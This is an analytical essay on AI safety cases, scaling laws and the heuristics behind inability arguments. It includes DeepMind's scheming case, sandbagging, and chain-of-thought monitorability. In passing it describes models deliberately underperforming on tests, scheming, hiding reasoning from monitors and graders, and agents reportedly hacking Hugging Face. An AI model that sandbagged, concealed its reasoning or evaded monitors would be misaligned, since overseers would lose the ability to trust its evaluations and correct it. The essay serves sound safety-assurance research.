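# Are AI safety cases well founded when they rest on scaling laws and rules of thumb?

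## What is a safety case, and what counts as theoretical grounding?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer usually writes it, a reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go into service. Nuclear operators, railways and aircraft makers have long used safety cases. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, began adopting the idea around 2024.

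Much of what these developers know about their models consists of regularities that have held so far. The best known are scaling laws, which are curves, usually power laws, that researchers fit to the way a model's measured performance changes with computing power ("compute"), data or size. There are also many rules of thumb, or empirical heuristics, for designing and training networks. People use them because they have worked in past trials, although there is no accepted explanation of why they work or where they stop working. A safety case that relies on such a heuristic may well reach a true conclusion, but whether it gives anyone good reason to believe that conclusion is a separate and harder question.

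### Where safety cases came from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules for particular products. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in that approach. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports critics' objection that the rules gave developers little incentive to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. With a safety case, the reviewer instead presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The developer must argue that the risk is low enough, not just show that it ran the standard tests.

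Developers may choose their own methods, which is much of the appeal of safety cases for AI. Buhl and colleagues point out that frontier systems are new, change quickly and lack a mechanistic explanation, so a regulator would struggle to write good rules for them. This limited understanding also makes it hard for developers to complete their safety arguments.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute set out a research agenda on them in 2024. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier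 AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

Even in older industries, there is only modest evidence that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report few empirical findings on their effect, though practitioners mostly think well of them. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the assurance field, object that AI safety cases tend to be written at the end of development. They argue that an aircraft is fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the case.

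### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2017) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system. Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a set of test results. The argument connects the two in small steps, often through intermediate subclaims. Each step needs a warrant, which is the reason the evidence or subclaims are enough to support the claim above them.

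In Rushby's toy example, the top claim is that a piece of software is correct. One subclaim is that engineers have tested it adequately, supported by the test results and a description of how they chose the tests. Version records confirm that the software they tested is the software in use. Without those records, even flawless results could be for a different program. In practice, warrants are sometimes missing. Feakins and colleagues found an AI template in which evidence is attached directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between.

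A safety case argument has two kinds of step. An evidential step goes from evidence to a claim, and the reviewer judges how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A reasoning step combines subclaims into a larger claim. Rushby wants the larger claim to follow logically, so that it must be true if all the subclaims are.

Many engineers accept something looser, in which the subclaims only make the claim plausible. Rushby's objection to this matters a good deal for heuristics. Write the loose step as

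p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ *suggest* c.

There must then be some further assumption, a, that closes the gap:

a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ *imply* c.

He allows that the original subclaims may need some adjustment to fit. If nobody can think of an assumption a that would make the conclusion follow, the loose step was a fallacy. Otherwise, doubt about the step is doubt about a, and the writer of the case ought to state a as a subclaim and look for evidence for it. Arguments about hazards are the usual example. Engineers list the hazards they have found and show that the design deals with each one. The conclusion that the system is safe follows only if the list is complete, so the case should include the subclaim that these are the only hazards. Reviewers can then ask how thoroughly the engineers searched.

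A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if true, removes or weakens the support for a claim, such as the discovery that testers used an earlier version of the software. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which show that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which show only that the claim does not follow from its support. Rushby does not find this distinction very useful, but it fits heuristics well. The doubt that a curve might bend just past the last data point removes a reason to think a model is safe without giving any reason to think it is dangerous. Reviewers are supposed to look for defeaters until they meet Rushby's demanding standard of indefeasibility, which requires that they can imagine no new information that would change their minds.

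### Four claims, and the difference between a fault and a failure

What does all this argument have to establish? Rushby divides "the system will do what we want" into four claims:

1. The requirements capture what the customer really wants.
2. The assumptions made about the world are true.
3. A system that follows the specification will meet the requirements, as long as the assumptions hold.
4. The implementation does follow the specification, again as long as the assumptions hold.

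Requirements describe the effects a system must have on the world. For example, an autopilot must hold altitude within some range. The specification describes how the system will produce those effects, and the implementation is the system itself, often software.

If any of the four claims is false, the system contains a fault. A failure occurs when the system violates one of its requirements in use. Only a fault can cause a failure, but a faulty system may run for years without failing because the circumstances that would expose the fault do not arise. The chance of failure on a given use is thus the chance that a fault exists times the chance that an existing fault causes a failure on that use. Tests detect failures, so a clean test record could mean either that the system has no faults or that the tests did not trigger the faults it has.

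Software can meet its requirements and still be unsafe if those requirements miss a hazard. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the implementation against its requirements, and that all such accidents came from requirements that did not deal with the hazards. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, where the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor.

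### Why a trained network has no specification

Claims 3 and 4 require a written specification. Programmers write ordinary software to match one. For a neural network, engineers write down an architecture, a training objective and a procedure for feeding in data. An automatic process then adjusts the network's numerical weights, billions of them in a large model, until its outputs score well. No document describes how the finished network turns an input into an output. A developer can publish a description of how the model should behave, but in Rushby's terms that is a set of requirements, because it doesn't specify how the model will meet them.

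So the two claims become a single large claim, that these weights satisfy the requirements, with no intermediate step to help a reviewer check it. Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers of general-purpose models do not know what people will use them for, so the environment, the requirements and the hazards are uncertain too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise contrasts AI with the "deterministic, specification-driven systems" for which engineers designed safety cases.

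Traditional engineers do a lot of extra work to avoid this position. A single adaptive control law could fly an aircraft from takeoff to cruise by adjusting itself along the way. Rushby reports that such laws are considered too unpredictable in aviation, so manufacturers instead use as many as 30 separately certified laws, with complex rules for switching between them.

AI developers are left with black-box methods: random testing, robustness checks, and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that these deliver "very low confidence". Tests cover only the inputs that the testers tried on the model they had. To conclude anything about other inputs or another model, a developer needs a rule for extending the results, and the strength of the conclusion depends heavily on what supports that rule.

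### Three grades of support for a rule

The weakest grounding is an unexplained regularity, such as a fitted curve with no account of why it has its shape, or a working practice that has gone well so far. A respectable example of such a practice is DO-178C, civil aviation's software guidelines, which list 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Committees chose these objectives, partly by revising earlier versions. As of 2017, investigators had traced no aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, but Rushby wrote that year that there was no good understanding of why the guidelines worked. The record is a good reason to trust them while aircraft and programming methods stay much the same. As those change, nobody can say which of the 71 objectives made the software safe, or whether they still do.

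A regularity is better grounded when we understand part of the mechanism behind it, though a partial mechanism gives only the direction of an effect, not its size or limits. For example, engineers often build a second version of a component independently of the original and compare the two outputs. This helps because separate teams will often make different mistakes. But they will sometimes make the same one, so we can't assume that the two versions fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such diversity raises reliability overall, but they find it very difficult to establish by how much, or that it helps in a particular case.

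The top grade is theoretical grounding, which means an independently tested account of why a rule holds, under what conditions, and what it implies for the claim at issue. Aerodynamics provides this for wings. Rushby remarks that nothing is more accurately modelled than the flow of air over a wing, and engineers can check the models in wind tunnels as well as in flight. The conditions are as valuable as the predictions because they show engineers where their guarantee ends, which the user of an unexplained regularity does not know. For example, engineers knew in advance that they could not guarantee safe flight without airspeed. When ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot detected the problem and handed control to the pilots. Knowing the limit did not save the aircraft, because the pilot misread the situation and stalled it.

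The last part of the definition matters because a good explanation of why a model's average prediction error falls as compute grows could still imply nothing about whether the model can help build a weapon.

### A running case

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model, A, and wants to train a model, B, with ten times the compute. Its board must approve the training run before B exists, so nobody can test B first. The developer offers an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question.

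Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe the usual form of inability arguments. A red team lists the ways a model could cause the harm, then designs "proxy tasks" chosen so that a model that can't do them can't carry out any of those plans either. The team then shows that the model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training aimed at them). Buhl and colleagues also include a forecast as evidence in their own sketch of an inability argument, extrapolating trends to account for improvements made after deployment.

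In the invented case the red team sets the danger threshold at success on 40% of the proxy tasks. The developer has tested five models, the smallest with a hundredth of A's compute and the largest A itself. They succeed on 3%, 4.2%, 6%, 8.5% and 12% of the tasks. A power law fits these scores closely, and on it success doubles with every tenfold increase in compute:

success rate = 12% × (compute ÷ A's compute)^0.30

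For B the formula gives 24%, comfortably below 40%. Laid out in Rushby's manner, the argument looks like this:

- **Top claim:** B cannot cause the harm in the setting described.
  - **Claim 1:** A model that succeeds on fewer than 40% of the proxy tasks cannot cause the harm.
  - **Claim 2:** B will succeed on fewer than 40%.
    - **Claim 2a:** The five scores are accurate, and fine-tuning brought out the best that each model could do. *Evidence: test reports.*
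    - **Claim 2b:** The power law fits the five scores. *Evidence: the fit.*
    - **Claim 2c:** The same power law still holds at ten times A's compute. *Theory is missing here.*

Claim 1 is also questionable because, as Clymer and colleagues admit, a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy. If the claim is nevertheless true, the reasoning is valid, and 2c is the assumption *a* that a less careful developer would have left unstated.

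More data of the same kind would add little support for it. The developer could train twenty more small models and make 2b almost certain without learning what happens above A. A close fit below A does not rule out B reaching the threshold. For that to happen, success would have to rise a little more than threefold over the next tenfold increase in compute, instead of doubling as before.

Bloomfield and Rushby call for theories that take an assessor "from something measured to something useful", and they ask specifically for ones that would support extrapolation from reduced models to deployed ones. A small example comes from aviation software, where engineers run tests to a coverage standard called MC/DC. If they measure no errors, the theory of MC/DC testing warrants the useful conclusion that the program contains no unreachable code.

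Nuclear engineering has a well-grounded inability argument. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a civil reactor cannot produce a nuclear explosion because, by design, its core holds too little fissile material. Physics determines how much material an explosion would need, and the designers stay below that amount. B's developer also has a limit, but no theory that connects compute to success on the proxy tasks.

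To support claim 2c, the developer can point out that the curve has held across a hundredfold range of compute, which is an unexplained regularity. If researchers found that success on these tasks depends on many small skills, which models acquire at a steady rate as compute grows, the claim would have a partial mechanism behind it. The board could then at least ask whether anything in B's training would disturb that mechanism. With a tested theory, the developer could work out how far the curve should continue before it bends, and whether B comes before that point.

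## Where do safety cases for advanced AI rely on rules of thumb?

The developer of model B openly stated its ungrounded assumption, claim 2c, that the power law still holds at ten times A's compute. Real policies and safety cases contain the same kind of assumption, but it is often harder to spot. Some of these assumptions are built into rules for deciding when to repeat the tests, or when testers have tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities.

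### How far can a model grow before the next test?

Tests for dangerous capabilities take too long to run continuously during training, so developers need a rule for how long the last results remain valid. Early policies stated the rule in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests at about every fourfold increase. OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework that December. The framework calls for new tests at least every twofold increase, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

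Either number is safe only if no model goes from harmless to dangerous between two tests. In the invented case, the fitted curve has an exponent of 0.30, so a fourfold increase in compute raises success on the proxy tasks from A's 12% to only 18%. Success would reach the 40% threshold within that interval only if the exponent were about 0.87, or about 1.74 for a doubling. If the developer ran no tests until B had its full tenfold increase, an exponent of 0.52 would be enough. Frequent tests therefore protect against much steeper curves, but they don't establish how steep the curve for a dangerous capability can get.

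*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, concludes that a threefold increase in compute or less could conceivably change the risks, which would make Anthropic's interval potentially unsafe and OpenAI's the wiser choice. It cites in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. One capability that took a fivefold increase is weak evidence for sudden jumps in capability within a threefold one. But a developer who picks an interval is claiming that such jumps won't happen within it, and that claim needs support too.

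OpenAI's more recent documents put capability levels at the centre. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment once a system reaches "High" capability, and during development as well once it reaches "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, provides for tests before deployment and for risk assessment throughout a model's life. Compute survives there as a legal threshold for which models the rules cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds a similar pattern across companies, which typically evaluate models during training, before deployment and afterwards. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.)

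Developers may return to a single number for overall progress, though. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed capability limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values would be hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second limitation is serious for a safety threshold, because two models with the same perplexity could differ a lot in what they can do.

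### The cyber inability template

Once a model exists, developers can test it, and one might expect the need for extrapolation to go away. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show why it doesn't. They set out a full inability argument for cyberattacks, with the aim of making explicit what developers already argue implicitly when they cite test results. Reduced to its main line, it runs:

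- Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - It poses no risk of novel kinds of attack.
  - It would not make attackers better at conventional attacks. For instance, it would not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in attacks on critical national infrastructure.
    - With the system's help, a non-expert still scores below the apprentice level on two sets of tasks, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them.
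      - The testers brought out the system's full abilities.

Goemans and colleagues narrow "conventional attacks" to a short list of scenarios by telling developers to test at least the easiest ones. They reason that if the system can't help with those, other areas of high concern are unlikely. This rule is sensible for human attackers, who mostly learn easy skills before hard ones. Applying it to an AI system assumes that tasks hard for people are also hard for the system.

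The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant has to break into a target system and find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to score, but a low score shows inability only if a system that fails the exercises would also fail in a real attack. Goemans and colleagues propose to support this with expert judgement and experiments on people of different skill levels, though they acknowledge that study participants may be less motivated than real attackers. They add that evaluators could have an incentive to choose tasks the system does badly on.

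The last claim in the list turns test scores into an upper limit. Testers try different prompts, give the system tools, and fine-tune it. They stop when they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. They then treat the plateau in their results as the limit of the system's ability, though methods they don't know might get more out of it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile state could have a private database of vulnerabilities and fine-tune the model better than the testers did. They suggest conservative thresholds as protection, which is reasonable, but a developer can't know how large a margin is enough without knowing how much better elicitation can get.

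In its governance framework, OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability, but an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, needs an upper bound. OpenAI therefore adds safety margins, and it reports having treated some models as past a threshold because it could not rule out that they had crossed it.

The template uses scaling trends at the bottom of this branch. A model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. Goemans and colleagues argue that fine-tuning would expose a sandbagging model, since the model could evade fine-tuning only after a sudden, large jump in capability. They suggest that developers look for evidence against such a jump by monitoring how training loss or task scores change with size or compute across the model family. They claim only that this "may in turn offer some evidence".

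Task scores don't support even that much. If a model is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), its score is too low, so a smooth curve could result from the sandbagging it is supposed to rule out. Training loss is harder to fake, but it is less closely related to a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2025 update still listed sandbagging among the areas for which the company was developing threat models and evaluations.

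Goemans and colleagues assume in three places, without evidence, that a breakdown is complete. One of these assumptions is harmless because every attack is by definition either conventional or novel. The other two are empirical claims. One is that a good proxy test depends only on the choice of tasks and thresholds, and the other is that poor technique and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. In their conclusion, they describe uncertainty about completeness as "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

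The branch on novel attacks is weaker still, because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. Its evidence consists of plans to monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case and take the system offline in an emergency. These plans are evidence that the developer would react, but not that there is no risk. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could spread faster than the developer responds, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Writing in 2024, they added that no earlier language model had led to novel cyberattacks, and they left attacks by AI systems acting on their own to later research because they considered them speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* links the incident to misaligned behaviour.

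None of this refutes the template, which its designers offer as a proof of concept, not a guarantee of safety. Buhl and colleagues likewise don't claim that their sketch of an inability case would be sufficient or sound. But doubts about individual parts add up quickly. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculate that 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment of the template would require 99.3% confidence in each part.

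### DeepMind's case on stealth and situational awareness

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for an actual model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in internal use at the company. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and how its developers train, deploy and oversee it.
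2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, so any doubt must be about the premises. This makes the case unusually easy to examine.

In Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield developed with Rushby, and set out to show that the system was not safe. Their long list of departures from the method's rules will persuade mainly readers who already accept the method, but their criticisms of the two premises don't depend on it.

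The first premise relies on a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause such harm. Their diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence. The reviewers found neither in the paper. They found only a short paragraph, which they call an intuitive analogy, asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company.

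They also offer two counterexamples in which faulty code caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

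The reviewers define severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than that, so it is a poor example by their own standard, but the CrowdStrike outage qualifies. DeepMind could reply that the outage was an accident, while the safety case is about deliberate sabotage. I think this reply is weak, because the faulty update passed ordinary controls even though no one had tried to disguise it.

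Phuong and colleagues cite expert consensus and two sources for the other half of the first premise, that basic situational awareness is necessary. The reviewers conclude that the literature supports a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety. The literature doesn't establish a minimum level below which a model is harmless. People or software around the model may also supply what it lacks. For example, a prompt can include details of the deployment, and an employee can grant access that the model would otherwise have to work out how to get.

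The second premise also relies on proxy tasks, such as stealth tests in which the model has to cover its tracks or evade a classifier. The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that matters in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They gave their verdicts in words because they considered numerical estimates too subjective to report.

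Phuong and colleagues had anticipated many of the objections. Among the defeaters they listed themselves are that:

- the tests may be too hard or too specific, so that a model could fail them and still manage real sabotage;
- poor elicitation or sandbagging may have lowered the scores;
- the human baselines are few and noisy;
- AI agents may act faster than people, get more opportunities to cause harm, and face weaker oversight.

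They regard these as important but expect the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that the case includes neither an estimate of the remaining risk nor an explanation of why it is acceptable. The expectation that the case will hold is itself a rule of thumb about how fast capabilities grow.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment decisions. If it was meant as research, DeepMind did well to publish the case's weak points, and the reviewers praise its clear structure and open-source tests. But the case gives almost no support for its main comparison, between a model and an employee, and it would need that support to justify giving a model access to a large company's systems.

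### Trust inherited from an earlier model

Developers cannot repeat this work for every new version, so they apply some models' results to others. Google DeepMind does this with "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level either, according to Barrett and colleagues' description of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card.

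The justification is that models with the same architecture and training recipe have tended to behave alike, so a modest change to one should produce a modest change in what it can do. But nobody knows which similarities matter. Two models may have the same architecture and differ only in some late training that makes one much better at using tools, and their total training compute would be almost the same.

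The reviewers also object that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so the developer is working to add abilities whose absence the safety case relies on. I find this the strongest objection in their report. Similarity is a decent guide when changes are unrelated to the property in question, but a much worse one when engineers are working to change that property. The reviewers want the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

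A safety result can also be inherited within a single model, when an assessor applies it to an agent built on that model. This assumes that whatever is added to the model doesn't change the result. DeepMind's tests mainly examined the model by itself, whereas a deployed agent also has tools, memory and software that links its actions together. The agent could do harm through a sequence of steps that each look innocent.

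OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines give a reason to distrust applying evidence from an older model to a newer one. They refer to "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If new complexity does emerge at each level, an older model is least informative about a newer one when the newer one is a real advance.

### Must models write out their reasoning?

One kind of argument for safety is that even if a model might be capable of harm, its developers would see it coming. This assumes that models have to write out hard reasoning. A standard language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each. If a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to carry intermediate results forward in the text it writes. People or other models can monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions.

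The rule that a model must write down a sufficiently complicated plan is better grounded than a fitted curve, because part of the mechanism is known. But the mechanism doesn't determine how complicated a harmful plan must be before the model has to write it down, and a more capable model may get more done between one token and the next. The mechanism also doesn't guarantee that the text means the same thing to a human reader as it does to the model. An architecture that passed internal states forward instead of text would remove the need for writing.

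OpenAI reported in September 2026 that reasoning had become less visible in GPT-6 Astra. According to InfoCom, the company also found more generally that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow, so it wants the criteria for crossing a first capability limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI's governance framework already includes models that can evade chain-of-thought monitoring in the second of its three risk tiers for loss of control.

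So OpenAI no longer assumes that the premise holds. In November 2026 it wrote that, during training and before deployment, it measures "monitorability", or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also advises developers to keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning. A grader that marked down suspicious thoughts could teach a model to leave them out of its written reasoning while still having them.

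Measuring the property is clearly better than assuming it, but testers can score a monitor only on misbehaviour they know about, and they must assume it does as well on the rest. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that an outside team from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI and assess four claims, including that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

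### What developers currently put in writing

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and not to deployment inside or outside the company. They mostly concern safeguards, such as sandboxes, live monitoring and tamper-proof records of what agents did. A safety case built on these safeguards depends less on forecasting a model's abilities, but someone still has to argue that the sandbox will hold against a model more capable than those used to test it. The guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds that block further progress. This addresses a weakness in every argument from test scores, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

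For deployment, the *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI to justifying in writing why the risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. This is close to what the DeepMind reviewers asked for. For model B, one such condition might be that approval lapses if a partly trained B, at twice A's compute, succeeds on more than 20% of the proxy tasks when the curve predicts 15%. This would limit how long the developer could rely on a wrong curve, though it wouldn't explain the curve.

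Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR has reviewed at least two of them, a pilot report in 2025 and one on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Outside companies that want to build on a frontier model get less help. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The analysts started from DeepMind's published safety case. They withdrew that case's warrant about oversight and had to consider that the agent's capabilities might grow during the period their claim was meant to cover. Barrett and colleagues write that such customers would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the underlying model, but that frontier developers do not currently provide them.

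## How far can a scaling law be trusted beyond its data?

The developer of model B wants to extend a curve tenfold beyond its last data point. Researchers have by now checked many such curves, and most of their evidence concerns loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The standard scaling law is

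loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. The number *a* sets how far above the floor a small model starts, and *b* sets how fast the gap closes. If b is 0.2, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap to 63% of its previous size. A popular variant, the Chinchilla law, replaces compute with the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), N, and the number of training tokens, D:

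loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe the usual way to fit it:

1. Train a "ladder" of models of different sizes and measure the loss of each on held-out text.
2. Choose a formula and a penalty for missing the measured losses. The common choice, the Huber penalty, grows more slowly for large misses, so that one bad training run doesn't dominate the fit.
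3. Search for the values of E, A, α, B and β that give the smallest total penalty. A search can get stuck in a poor solution, so the original procedure starts from 4,500 different points and keeps the best result.
4. Put a larger N and D into the formula and read off the predicted loss.

None of these steps tests the formula above the largest model in the ladder.

### Two curves through the same points

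Suppose a developer has trained models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute, and two formulas are in the running:

| Compute | 1 + 2C^(−0.2) | 3C^(−0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.38 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 100,000 | 1.20 | 0.95 |

Up to 1,000 units, the curves never differ by more than about 6%. Precise measurements would tell them apart, but four noisy ones might not. At 100,000 units, the curve without a floor predicts a loss of 0.95, which no amount of compute could reach on the other curve. The gap is even larger when measured in compute. Reaching a loss of 1.20 takes 100,000 units on the curve with a floor, but only about 9,500 on the curve without one.

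A safety argument needs more than a forecast of loss. To get from a training budget to harm in the world, it has to make four links:

- from compute to loss;
- from loss to capability, such as success on the proxy tasks;
- from capability to harmful behaviour;
- from average behaviour to rare failure.

B's developer fitted success directly against compute, which merges the first two links into one curve with five data points.

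### From compute to loss

This link has by far the best support. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) reviews work that found power laws in vision, language and audio, across many architectures, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that some of the loss trends that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020 span more than seven orders of magnitude. Laboratories test small models to choose the designs of expensive ones, so they have strong financial reasons to notice if the trends fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that more training compute still improves models, though it describes a plateau before 2030 as plausible, for example if data or energy run short.

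Extending a trend by one factor of ten is a modest step if it has already held for seven, but B's developer wants to extend one that has held for only two. Extrapolation is tested only when someone makes a forecast from the small end of the range and later checks it at the large end. Fitting a curve to existing data doesn't test it, even if the data span seven orders of magnitude. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, report no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can be accurately projected.

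Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which quantified a scaling law. Only 28 of the 51 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 released their scores or model checkpoints. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used had fewer than 50, and some had as few as four. Only 13 trained any model above 2 billion parameters. The published laws may still be right, but outsiders can't check many of them. Most of the evidence also comes from models far smaller than the ones that safety cases are about.

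The best-known disagreement in the field shows how long an error can last even when loss is easy to measure. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that training data should grow more slowly than model size N, as N^0.74, so a model ten times larger should get about 5.5 times the data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who produced the Chinchilla law, found that the two should grow roughly equally, so the larger model should get ten times the data. Later researchers traced most of the gap to details such as the learning-rate schedule and whether certain parameters counted towards a model's size. Li and colleagues add that another team could not recover Hoffmann's fitted law by following the published method. Both sides agreed that loss falls as a power law but disagreed about its coefficients, which determine the forecast for a particular model.

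Mlodozeniec and Frei show that a scaling law's coefficients can be ambiguous even without mistakes in training or measurement. They built an algorithm that searches the whole range of possible fits and proves which ones come close to the best. On synthetic data, they found two curves with penalties within 1% of the smallest possible. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

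They also ran the standard procedure on four series of real models of increasing scale from the literature, including Llama 3's, and looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the procedure's own. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread comes from poor searching. The standard procedure's fitting penalty was 2% to 180% above the minimum, so a better search would rule out some of the curves.

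These factors are less alarming than they look, for two reasons. Loss curves are flat at the large end, so a small difference in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The factors also come from an extension of 300 times, which is much longer than B's tenfold extension. But Mlodozeniec and Frei considered only curves of the standard form, so their range is too narrow if the true curve has some other shape. A developer should at least report the whole range of predictions from curves that fit about equally well, and B's developer has reported only one prediction.

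### From loss to capability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it may not track any one dangerous skill, but it is related to ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models of different sizes with the same loss tended to do equally well on tasks. In the best case, the task score is a simple function of the loss that a developer can extrapolate.

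Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to use, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's models improved steadily, while the other's alternately improved and worsened. The groups had set up the test differently, including in the number of answer choices. One group's results on another task, BoolQ, seemed to show no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training data looked better.

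The 39% is not the probability that claim 2c is true. B's five scores already show a clean trend, which most of the 46 tasks did not, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods might make more tasks predictable. Their results count more strongly against the idea that a clean trend is a property of the task. If a change in answer format can destroy a trend, a change in B's architecture, training data or tools might do so too, and a developer who spends ten times as much on a model usually changes other things as well.

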